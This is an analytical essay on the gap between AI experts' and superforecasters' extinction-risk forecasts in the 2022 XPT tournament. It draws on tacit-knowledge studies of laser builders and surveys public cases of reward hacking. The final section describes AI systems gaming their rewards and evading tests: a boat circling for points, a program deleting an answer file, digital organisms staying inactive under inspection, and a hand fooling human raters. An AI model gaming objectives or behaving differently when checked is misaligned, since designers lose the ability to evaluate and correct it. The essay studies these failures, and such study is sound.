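# Tacit and published knowledge of AI failures in the disagreement between AI experts and forecasters over extinction risk

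## The 2022 tournament and four explanations of the gap

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) and generalist forecasters disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute measured this disagreement in its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's account of the AI results, written with Rose Hadshar, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accurate short-range forecasts mostly on politics and economics, gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to persuade each other.

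One proposed explanation is that AI researchers see systems fail at work in ways that seldom reach the news. Two such failures are reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend, and brittleness, in which a system that works well in ordinary conditions fails when its inputs or training conditions change slightly. Someone who has dealt with both for years may have tacit knowledge of them, which comes from practice and cannot be gained from written accounts alone. A forecaster could then read every paper on the subject and still underrate the danger. The rival view is that papers, posts and public lists had described these failures before the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, so any forecaster could have taken them into account.

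### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure to Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). Each participant first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters in some teams and experts from all the risk areas in others, and asked everyone to revise their forecasts. Next they merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters argued with each other directly. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and revised once more. Participants explained their forecasts throughout, writing more than five million words by Karger's estimate, and each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' arguments.

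The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions that ran beyond 2030. Participants also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and they scored higher the closer their predictions were.

The AI questions covered two outcomes, catastrophe and extinction. Catastrophe meant that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction meant that AI wipes out humanity or reduces the world's population below 5,000. Neither definition covers a future in which people permanently lose control of AI systems but survive in large numbers, so an expert who worries mainly about loss of control could honestly give a low figure on both questions.

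The institute's full report counts 80 experts among the 169 participants: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate. That leaves 89 superforecasters. Hadshar's post evidently swaps the two figures, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, even though its own results table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

Two analysts chose the AI experts from their publication records and work histories, and a third settled disagreements. The experts ranged from well-published researchers at leading AI laboratories to generalist risk researchers at think tanks. A person could count as an AI expert without ever having trained an AI system, so the 3% is at best a diluted measure of what people with hands-on knowledge believed. It is also the median of only 29 AI experts' answers to the extinction question.

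### The size of the gap

After the tournament, the institute sent participants a further survey, which asked about extinction on the assumption that certain kinds of AI had arrived by 2070. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the economy. It defined transformative AI by a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its previous annual peak. Hadshar reports answers from 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts, along with the unconditional forecasts that the survey's respondents had made in the tournament. The experts' unconditional forecasts come from 21 people. The table gives the medians for both sets of forecasts, and its last column divides the experts' odds by the superforecasters' odds.

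| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8.1 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6.3 |
| Extinction by 2100, tournament forecasts of the later survey's respondents only | 0.225% | 2% | 9.0 |
| Later survey: extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6.3 |
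| Later survey: extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3.1 |
| Later survey: extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.4 |

Odds are the useful unit because evidence acts on them by multiplication. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 0.38% corresponds to odds of 0.0038/0.9962, or about 0.0038, and 3% corresponds to 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, states:

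new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 8 to move one person from 0.38% to 3%.

A likelihood ratio of 8 is a lot to expect from knowledge of everyday failures. To use invented numbers, researchers might have a 90% chance of meeting frequent reward hacking in a world where AI goes on to kill everyone, and a 60% chance in a world where engineers eventually get the problem under control. Meeting it would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raise an estimate of 0.38% to about 0.57%. For a ratio of 8, the second probability would have to be around 11%. Cheating and breakdowns are common in young technologies that turn out well, so their occurrence alone cannot justify such a large ratio. More specific knowledge might, such as practitioners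 finding that repairs do not last or that failures grow harder to detect as systems improve. Those findings would be much less probable in a world where the problem is on its way to a solution. The ratios from several weak observations can also multiply to 8 if the observations are independent, but fifty examples of the same fault are far from independent.

The calculation also treats the two groups as if they were one person before and after gaining experience. The experts' median of 3% could come from answers clustered near 3% or from a split between a very worried camp and an unworried one. There is also no reason to think that the experts would have given 0.38% without their experience. An expert who believed 2% before working with AI systems would need a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 to reach 3%. Hands-on knowledge would need a ratio of 8 to explain the whole gap between the medians if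 the two groups were otherwise alike.

Superforecasters' doubt that AGI will arrive at all might explain some of the gap, but the later survey suggests it is not the main cause. When told to assume AGI by 2070, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction and experts gave 6%, and the ratio of the groups' odds fell only from 9.0 to 6.3. A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. If extinction by 2100 requires AGI by 2070, dividing each group's unconditional figure by its conditional one implies that superforecasters give AGI by 2070 about a 22% chance and experts about 33%. Disagreement about whether AGI will arrive by then contributes a factor of 1.5 to the gap, and disagreement about what happens afterward contributes a factor of 6.

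The decomposition is weak evidence by itself. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the median date for an advanced AI system was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The tournament described this system through a long list of capabilities. A group with a median date of 2060 should give such a system more than a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, well above 22%. However, the definitions differ, and medians from separate questions do not combine the way one person's beliefs would.

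In the row for transformative AI, where both groups assume an economic transformation, the ratio drops to about 3. According to Karger, the experts gave a 25% chance of annual world growth above 15% before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. A fair part of the disagreement may therefore be about how much AI will change the world, and familiarity with reward hacking is little help in answering that question. The groups also differ on when extinction might happen, since the ratio is 200 for extinction by 2030, about 8 for 2100, and lower still in the conditional question about 2200.

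The figures 6% and 1% are easy to misread because they were also the medians for extinction by 2100 from all causes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. At one point in his interview, Karger gives them as the figures for AI alone, apparently by mistake, since elsewhere in the interview he gives 3% and 0.38% for AI.

### Arguments over an expert advantage

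In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the organisers brought together people who knew the field and people good at prediction, expecting their views to converge. They did not, so readers had to decide whom to believe. An exchange in the comments under Hadshar's post sets out the main positions.

One explanation came from a commenter who attributed the gap to how the experts were chosen and questioned. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is widespread, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material also listed earlier estimates of AI risk, most of them at or near 5%, and the commenter suspected that experts stayed close to these numbers while superforecasters felt freer to depart from them. The forum user titotal makes the same two points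 in another thread, *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*. Both support the second point with a survey of the general public in which the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the wording of the question changed. Both points could explain the gap even if the experts knew nothing that the forecasters did not.

Another commenter replied that the AI experts might have benefited from their expertise on AI. Someone responded that intelligence analysts have expertise in geopolitics, yet superforecasters beat them by combining many opinions. The respondent added that the superforecasters had seen the same surveys of AI experts as everyone else, and asked why the experts had failed to convince them.

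The defender of expertise argued that AI is a special case. Most people grow up with news and books about world politics and so have a passable model of it, but the news hardly covers technical work on AI safety. Political events have natural comparison classes, such as past elections or wars, from which anyone can take a base rate, while AI has few. The subject is also technical, and the systems do not exist yet. The defender quoted Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, who recalled that many of his colleagues took recent progress in AI for another round of hype. The first commenter granted some of this but answered that forecasting extinction by AI is partly a geopolitical question, because humanity would have to lose a struggle, and that people who write software have no special insight into weapons or how states respond to threats.

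None of this shows that the experts have tacit knowledge. The remark about the news comes closest, but it describes ignorance that a few weeks of reading the right papers could fix. The case against the experts is also incomplete, because superforecasters beat intelligence analysts on questions with many precedents and may not have the same advantage on a technology that has none.

The tournament's other results somewhat favour the sceptics. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower risks. Hadshar reports that in the top fifth by this score, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among AI experts and 0.088% among superforecasters. However, the expert median comes from only five people. The superforecasters scored highly because they predicted one another well, and the two groups were about equally good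 at predicting experts. Nobody knows yet whether people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate about the distant future.

Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and that they overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be. The researchers suggest a psychological explanation, that people look for confirming evidence when a wrong forecast is less likely to embarrass them. Someone who believes experts have an advantage can reply that knowledge of how AI systems fail would produce the same pattern if the failures become deadly only in systems much more capable than those of the next few years.

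The estimates for nuclear war are harder to reconcile with the tacit-knowledge explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that, in percentage points, experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. For extinction, measured in odds, that contrast nearly disappears. Nuclear experts gave about 0.55% by 2100 and superforecasters 0.074%, a ratio of 7.5, which is almost the same as for AI. Knowledge of misbehaving AI systems cannot have produced the nuclear gap. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risk, which suggests some general difference in outlook or recruitment. That difference does not extend to every hazard, since both groups put the risk from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Nuclear specialists may have tacit knowledge of their own, but the claim would then be about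 experts in general and would need separate evidence in each field.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

If a difference in knowledge of AI failures explains part of the gap, the forecasters may have lacked that knowledge, or been unmoved by it, for any of several reasons. These possibilities have different consequences, so later events can distinguish them.

If the knowledge is tacit, reading more papers will not change forecasters' views, however good the papers are, because the part that matters is lost when it is written down. People who train and test models should also be more concerned than people who study AI policy from published work, including those the tournament counted as AI experts. A forecaster who starts training and testing models should become more concerned while doing so.

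Withheld knowledge is knowledge that someone could write down, or already has, but that is not public, such as a company's internal test results. While it stays withheld, insiders will worry more than outsiders, as they would if the knowledge were tacit. But withheld knowledge can be published. Once a laboratory releases its account of how a model misbehaved, forecasters who read it should revise their estimates of the risk upwards, and the gap should narrow without anyone having to work in a laboratory.

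The facts may also have been public by October 2022 but unread by the forecasters. This would be understandable, since participants had dozens of questions to answer across several fields. In that case, giving forecasters the existing papers and enough time to read them should change their forecasts without any new disclosure. The arguments for higher risk in their rationales should also contain little or nothing about reward hacking or brittleness.

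The remaining explanation is that forecasters knew about the failures and gave them little weight. They may have thought that engineers would fix such faults, that regulators would step in, or that killing nearly everyone is too difficult for a faulty machine. If so, more reading or new publications of the same sort will not change their estimates, because they already accept that the failures happen but dispute what they imply.

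A null result from a reading exercise is therefore ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people whose estimates were even further apart, at 20% for the concerned participants and 0.12% for the sceptics. If the sceptics in such a group read a great deal and don't change their estimates, the knowledge may be tacit, or they may have understood it and found it unimportant. Distinguishing these explanations requires checking whether people who work closely with AI systems are more worried. That comparison is hard to interpret because people who already fear AI may choose to work on its safety, in which case their experience didn't cause their worry. Estimates from the same people before and after they began the work would be much better evidence than a comparison between professions.

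Several causes could together produce the factor of 8, because likelihood ratios multiply. If reading the whole published record doubled the median superforecaster's estimate to 0.76%, withheld knowledge, tacit knowledge and the differences in outlook that the nuclear figures suggest would have to account for the remaining factor of about 4.

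## How tacit knowledge was shown to exist: the laser builders

Tacit knowledge can explain part of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters only if there is some way to recognise it. When people say that a job can be learned only by doing it, the knowledge may be tacit, but the manual may also be bad or the reader careless.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, brought the idea of tacit knowledge into the study of science, summing it up as the fact that we can know more than we can tell. Most people, for example, can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but cannot say how. This example does not show that a reader with the best available description would fail at the task, which is the claim that matters for forecasters working from published papers. The sociologist Harry Collins found evidence on that claim in the early 1970s. *The TEA Set* (1974) traces how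 British physicists learned to copy a new kind of laser.

### Seven laboratories and one design

A gas laser produces its beam by passing an electric discharge through a gas. Higher gas pressure gives a more powerful beam, but it also makes the discharge more likely to collapse into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this problem by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the tube instead of along it. The device first worked in early 1968, and Origin announced it in 1970 after two years of military secrecy. It became known as the TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". It was a modest machine by the standards of physics, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

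In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Two were run by the government and five were university departments. He asked each laboratory to name others. To check for omissions, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through research grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original ones. These checks found no others. He interviewed scientists at all seven laboratories, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

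Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. Each laboratory that succeeded had learned from another that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins mapped twelve such links, four of which involved somebody moving between laboratories for a longer period. A British defence laboratory he calls Grimbledon helped most of the others, while the universities saw one another as competitors and shared little.

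Builders who had inspected a working laser often failed at first and had to visit or telephone again. One British group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser. In his later book *Changing Order* (1985), he wrote that scientists did not know whether they had the expertise they needed until they tried to build the laser.

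### What the written accounts lacked

Even successful builders did not know which details mattered. A scientist at Origin told Collins that another laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, the tendency to oppose changes in current. At the time, nobody thought this inductance was important. The scientist noticed it only because of his previous experience.

Collins gave another example, not in the 1974 paper, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Someone working from a correct circuit diagram, which does not show how long the wires should be, would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from the capacitor to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to work. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen the capacitor on a metal frame close to the electrode and built the same frame.

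Instructions could also mislead by being too exact. According to Collins, one laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found these electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed them roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. Collins estimated that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Even the experts understood the device poorly. One builder told Collins that he had four theories of how it worked and that they contradicted each other.

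A more ordinary explanation for the failures is that authors withheld knowledge, and Collins found plenty of evidence for it. The early articles served mainly to establish who had been first. A member of Origin said that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Some hosts also held back, answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing, so visitors missed whatever they did not know to ask about. In the Physics Today interview, Collins recalled that the journals had contained very good information on building the laser. This is hard to reconcile with his 1974 account, which deserves more weight because he wrote it while the interviews were still going on.

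The study suggests a test. Knowledge is tacit if competent people with the complete written account fail at a task, while equally competent people who have had contact with practitioners succeed. The readers must be competent and the account complete, because otherwise the readers might fail for lack of ability or because the writers withheld the answer. The physicists were competent, but the early articles were far from complete.

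A better trial was just beginning when Collins wrote. A newer article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool, and an American university laboratory had set out to build a laser from it. The laboratory first telephoned the article's authors to check the tolerances, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins published before the outcome was clear, but the call had already spoiled the trial because the laboratory was no longer relying on the article alone.

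Withholding still cannot explain everything. People could not have withheld the importance of an inductance they had not noticed, and secrecy probably does not explain why go-betweens who had all the details failed. Collins did not claim that building the laser from publications was impossible. He also acknowledged picking a field likely to show the effect, since it was new and much of its know-how took the form of visible apparatus.

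### Knowledge that nobody has written down yet

A later case is closer to the dispute over AI, because some of the crucial facts were already in print. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) examines a measurement that Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat. A team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals ring for a very long time once set vibrating. The team measured a quality factor, or Q, which indicates how long a crystal rings, of up to 400 million. No Western laboratory got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999, when a Moscow physicist worked with a team in Glasgow for a week and they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

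Collins used the case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass to each other through personal contact. The last column of the table shows what his descriptions imply about writing.

| Kind of knowledge | Why a reader misses it | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | Yes |
| Mismatched salience | The author does not realise the reader needs it, and the reader does not know to ask | Yes, once either of them notices |
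| Ostensive | Pointing, demonstrating or handling conveys it, while words and pictures do not | Not adequately |
| Unrecognised | The practitioner does something important without knowing that it is important | Yes, once someone understands why it matters |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | The practitioner cannot say how they do it, as with forming sentences in a native language | Disputed |

Collins counts concealed knowledge as tacit in a broad sense, but it is the same as withheld knowledge. Mismatched salience and unrecognised knowledge are tacit only until someone works out what readers are missing. Knowledge about the laser's inductance was of this kind, and a writer can now explain it in one sentence. So evidence that outsiders lacked some tacit knowledge in 2022 would not show that they must always lack it.

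The Russians' book had mentioned a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the supporting thread touched the crystal, and had included a diagram with a very short thread, which readers could easily have taken for a rough sketch. By watching their visitor, the Glasgow physicists learned how much such details mattered and how patient they had to be. They had tended to accept a value after several runs gave the same answer, while he would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed one. Collins notes that scientists have no exact language for how much care a step requires.

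Researchers could still report part of their tacit knowledge in numbers. Collins suggests that they should state in their papers how hard a result was to obtain. In his made-up example, the first success takes 17 months and 165 runs, and each new sample now takes about seven runs. AI researchers could likewise count how many times they tried to repair a fault and how often it came back.

The Glasgow physicists also picked up the Russians' confidence. After exchange visits in 1998, they were sure the Russian results were right, although they had never seen a high reading. They stayed sure even when a crystal their visitor had left behind gave only 20 million. The visitor then checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was worse than he had said. Their trust was justified, but close colleagues can also share a mistake. A forecaster who became more worried after a month in an AI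 laboratory might have acquired the researchers' knowledge, or only their confidence.

Scholars still disagree about where to draw the line between tacit and explicit knowledge. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), says Collins came to see an important part of tacit knowledge as belonging to a society rather than to any one person. One example is the craft knowledge that laboratories struggle to share without exchanging staff. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that people exploit the unclear boundary in labour disputes and in protecting their professional autonomy. Experts have an interest in saying that outsiders cannot understand their work, so their word alone is weak evidence that their knowledge is tacit.

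### What conversation can teach

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans also studied how much expertise a person can gain by talking to practitioners without doing the work. They use "interactional expertise" to mean a command of a field's language and judgement that comes from long conversation with the people in it. They consider reading the field's papers a poor substitute, partly because an outsider cannot tell which papers the practitioners take seriously.

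Collins, Evans and colleagues tested for interactional expertise by adapting the imitation game, which Alan Turing had proposed as a way of judging machine intelligence. A judge who has a particular expertise types questions to two hidden people, one who shares it and one who pretends to. If judges cannot tell them apart, the pretender has interactional expertise. In small experiments published in 2006, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and judges had trouble identifying them. People with normal vision did much worse at pretending to be colour-blind. People without perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it, also did badly at pretending to have it. The researchers' explanation is that colour-blind people spend their lives among others who talk about colours, while the other pretenders had no comparable experience.

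Collins, who had first visited gravitational-wave researchers in 1972, took part in a similar test himself. He and a physicist from that field answered written questions about it, and nine specialists compared their answers. Seven could not decide which answers were the physicist's, and two thought Collins's were.

These results weaken the claim that only people who train AI systems can have a practitioner's sense of how they fail. A forecaster might get it by talking to such people for years, but the tournament lasted only four months. Any of the tournament's AI experts who had never trained a system could resemble the laser go-betweens, who had all the details but could not pass on what a builder knew. However, passing an imitation game shows only that someone talks as practitioners do, and practitioners may be wrong about the future.

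### From a skill to a probability

The laser builders needed a skill, but a forecaster only has to judge a probability. An insurer can price the risk of lorry accidents without being able to drive a lorry. If forecasting AI risk is like this, physicists' failure to build a laser from papers is weak evidence that superforecasters couldn't judge the risk that way.

The insurer, however, has records of many accidents. A forecaster would need similar figures on how often AI systems misbehave and how often repairs last. If nobody has compiled them, a researcher who has repaired the same kind of fault many times may be the only person with a rough idea of these rates, and may have learned it only through practice. The sapphire case supports this reply, since readers of the Russian book could learn about the grease and still underestimate the care required. But the reply would be weaker if researchers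 reported difficulty as Collins proposes, because counts of attempts and relapses would give forecasters much of the information they lack.

An example with invented probabilities shows how far this sense of difficulty could move an estimate. Suppose extinction requires that serious faults persist in very powerful AI systems, that people fail to contain these systems, and that nearly everyone dies as a result. If these steps have probabilities of 20%, 10% and 19%, each assuming the steps before it, the product is 0.38%, the same as the superforecasters' median. Experience of repairing faults bears mostly on the first step. A researcher who convinced the forecaster that serious faults were certain to persist would raise the estimate to 1.9%. A forecaster starting at 0.38% could reach the experts' 3% by changing the first step alone only if they had initially given that step a probability of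 about 13% or less. Experience might also affect the second step, if researchers find that faulty systems are hard to monitor, but it has little bearing on whether a machine could kill nearly everyone.

Collins's test is also hard to apply to forecasts of extinction. In the Physics Today interview, he said it was easy to tell when a TEA laser was working, because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. When he tried to study gravitational-wave detectors in the same way in 1972, he could not tell which ones worked, because physicists disagreed about whether a good detector should detect anything. Pinch (2013) sees a tension between Collins's account of such disputes and his treatment of tacit knowledge as something real, and questions what some of his examples show. Extinction forecasts have the same problem as the early detectors, since no agreed result shows who has the relevant knowledge.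 Researchers could apply the test to smaller predictions, such as whether a particular fault will return after a repair.

### When to trust experience

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had studied its successes, for instance among fire commanders. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and that the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them.

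Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Outside researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses about specific incidents. Some of the cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A training programme now teaches these cues to new nurses.

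People who train AI systems often meet the two conditions for reliable intuition about failures in experiments. They run many experiments, see the results fairly soon, and can check whether a suspiciously good score came from cheating, so they may well be right when they sense that a result is wrong. But someone whose job is to search for misbehaviour will see a great deal of it and may overestimate how common it is.

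Neither condition holds for human extinction. It has never happened, so nobody has had feedback on a forecast of it. Kahneman and Klein regard even long-term political forecasting as practically impossible, and cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They also describe "fractionated expertise", in which professionals are skilled at some tasks but unskilled at closely related ones. These professionals often cannot tell where their skill ends, and feeling confident does not help them tell. An AI researcher may be excellent at predicting when a repair will fail but no better than anyone else at predicting whether such failures will kill everyone.

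The two conditions apply to intuition, but experts can also reason explicitly. A researcher could argue for high risk from a well-founded belief that repairs seldom last. That argument would also depend on premises about containment and human survival, which the researcher has no special practice in judging. Superforecasters have no practice in predicting extinction either, so their record on short-range questions does not show that 0.38% is a better estimate than 3%.

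## Reward hacking: the boat race and the public lists of failures

Reward hacking was probably the easier for an outsider to read about of the two kinds of failure that AI researchers see at work. OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, described the best-known case, a boat race, on its website in 2016. By the summer of 2022, a forecaster could also find a public spreadsheet of about 60 similar cases, an essay from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, a brief for policymakers, and a paper measuring how the problem changes as AI systems grow more capable. Two more papers on related failures came out in October 2022, the tournament's last month.

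### A boat that never finished the race

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. During training, the reward is the agent's only information about what its designer wants.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course, though most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The researchers rewarded the agent for its score because they assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

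The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a wide circle, timed to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

Some invented figures show why circling was the better policy. Suppose the course has 40 targets worth 25 points each, so a boat that hits them all and finishes scores 1,000. A circle in the lagoon takes six seconds and hits three targets, for 75 points. In a two-minute game the agent can complete 20 circles and score 1,500, passing 1,000 on the 14th circle. Fires and collisions only lose the agent time, because the score does not include them.

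The obvious fix is to add a bonus for finishing, but a bonus large enough for one agent can be too small for a more skilful one. In this example, the bonus would have to exceed 500 points. If a more skilful agent took only four seconds per circle, it would complete 30 circles and score 2,250 points, and the bonus would have to exceed 1,250.

In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind essay, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a condition that would have prevented the circling. They treat the targets as a shaping reward, which designers add along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn, though in OpenAI's own account the targets were how the game kept score. A shaping reward can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". This means that each position has a value, such as the distance covered so far, and the agent receives the change in that value with each move.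 Going forward earns points and going back loses the same number, so a full circle earns nothing.

OpenAI suggested other remedies: imitating human players, having people rate the agent's behaviour, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough, though they warned that all these methods could have their own faults.

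A reader who has never trained an agent can understand from the post what went wrong and why, so tacit knowledge explains little more about this failure. People with experience of training agents had not expected it.

### Krakovna's list

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, posted a list of such cases on her personal blog. She drew on earlier collections by the writer Gwern Branwen, the researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, and Joel Lehman and colleagues. Lehman's group had gathered anecdotes from people who evolve programs by simulated natural selection. Krakovna includes only reward hacking and leaves out solutions that are merely surprising or poor. Anyone can submit a case through an online form, and she checks whether it fits.

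The list began with 30 cases, and people soon contributed 20 more through the form. Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60 in April 2020. An undated copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. The total during the tournament was therefore probably a little over 60.

At least 16 of the 62 cases date from before 2010. The earliest, from the 1980s, concern Eurisko, a program that won a war-game competition two years running by exploiting loopholes in the rules. A bicycle-riding agent from 1998 had much the same fault as the boat. Its designers rewarded progress towards a goal but did not penalise moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the goal. A simulated soccer robot, rewarded for touching the ball, learned to vibrate against it. The soccer example comes from a 1999 paper that identifies which changes to a reward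 leave the best policy unchanged, so the mathematical remedy for circling was published 17 years before the boat race.

In other entries, programs exploited the test. The designers of a program that repaired software judged it by comparing its output with a file of correct answers, and the program deleted the file and output nothing. A program playing Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing.

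The entry that bears most on extinction risk comes from a 2001 paper on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. A researcher wanted to stop them from replicating faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it outpaced its parent. The organisms evolved to stay inactive during the test and replicate quickly outside it. He then randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to tell apart from normal conditions. The organisms evolved again, this time to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up replication, so some of them passed. Failed repairs like this one are more telling evidence than the original failures, and this one was on a public list.

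Krakovna found that people who hear of a single case tend to respond that the designer can just close that loophole. Fifty cases make this response less convincing, because each loophole looks obvious only in hindsight. As she says, the cases show how many forms the problem can take. They are weaker evidence of how serious it is, because contributors were looking for failures and many of the cases share a cause, such as a bug in a physics simulator.

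The list was easy to find and read. The games site Kotaku covered it, and the blog Boing Boing recommended it to general readers as great fun. The light tone may have limited the list's effect on forecasters. Nearly all the entries concern games, simulated creatures, robots or evolved circuits. Only one involves a language model, which began to produce obscene text after a programming error reversed the sign of its reward. A forecaster in 2022 could have read all 62 entries and concluded that they showed only odd behavior in toy systems.

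### What DeepMind and Georgetown told general readers

The DeepMind essay argues against that conclusion. In one of its examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block upside down. To rule this out, they would also have had to require that the top face be above the bottom face and that the red block line up with the blue one. Krakovna and colleagues note that it is easy to miss one such condition.

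They also describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and a ball, which made the person judging it think it had grasped the ball. Human feedback, one of OpenAI's proposed remedies, had therefore itself produced reward hacking by 2017. Krakovna and colleagues see simulator bugs as one example of mistaken assumptions by designers, which also occur in real-world tasks. They add that an agent acting in the real world might interfere with the reward signal itself. This problem is known as reward tampering, and an XPT team also discussed it.

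The essay's main claim about the future is that good algorithms find loopholes that poor ones miss, so as algorithms improve, designers must specify tasks more accurately just to keep failures from increasing. This is a reason to expect the problem to grow, and it was public two years before the tournament. The essay supports the claim with examples and reasoning rather than measurements.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021) for policymakers. It retells the boat race, cites Krakovna's list, and distinguishes between what a designer wants, what the designer writes down, and what the system does. Rudner and Toner say the simplest failures usually become obvious well before a system is in use. They worry more about subtle failures that appear only after long use or at large scale. Their examples include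 social media platforms whose systems maximised engagement and came to recommend extremist material, and an Amazon recruiting tool that learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

A forecaster could find support for either side in this brief. Rudner and Toner thought specification problems were unlikely to cause major harm while machine learning was used only in simple, limited applications. They expected more trouble as systems took on complex tasks, and knew of no method that could guarantee a system would do what its designer wanted. Someone who gave a low estimate of extinction risk after reading the brief may just have expected engineers to solve the problem in time.

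On 7 October 2022, 24 days before the forecasts closed, DeepMind published *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022). It describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Unlike reward hacking, this can happen even when the reward is correct. The accompanying paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), classes it as a failure of robustness and gives hypothetical examples of how it could lead to catastrophe.

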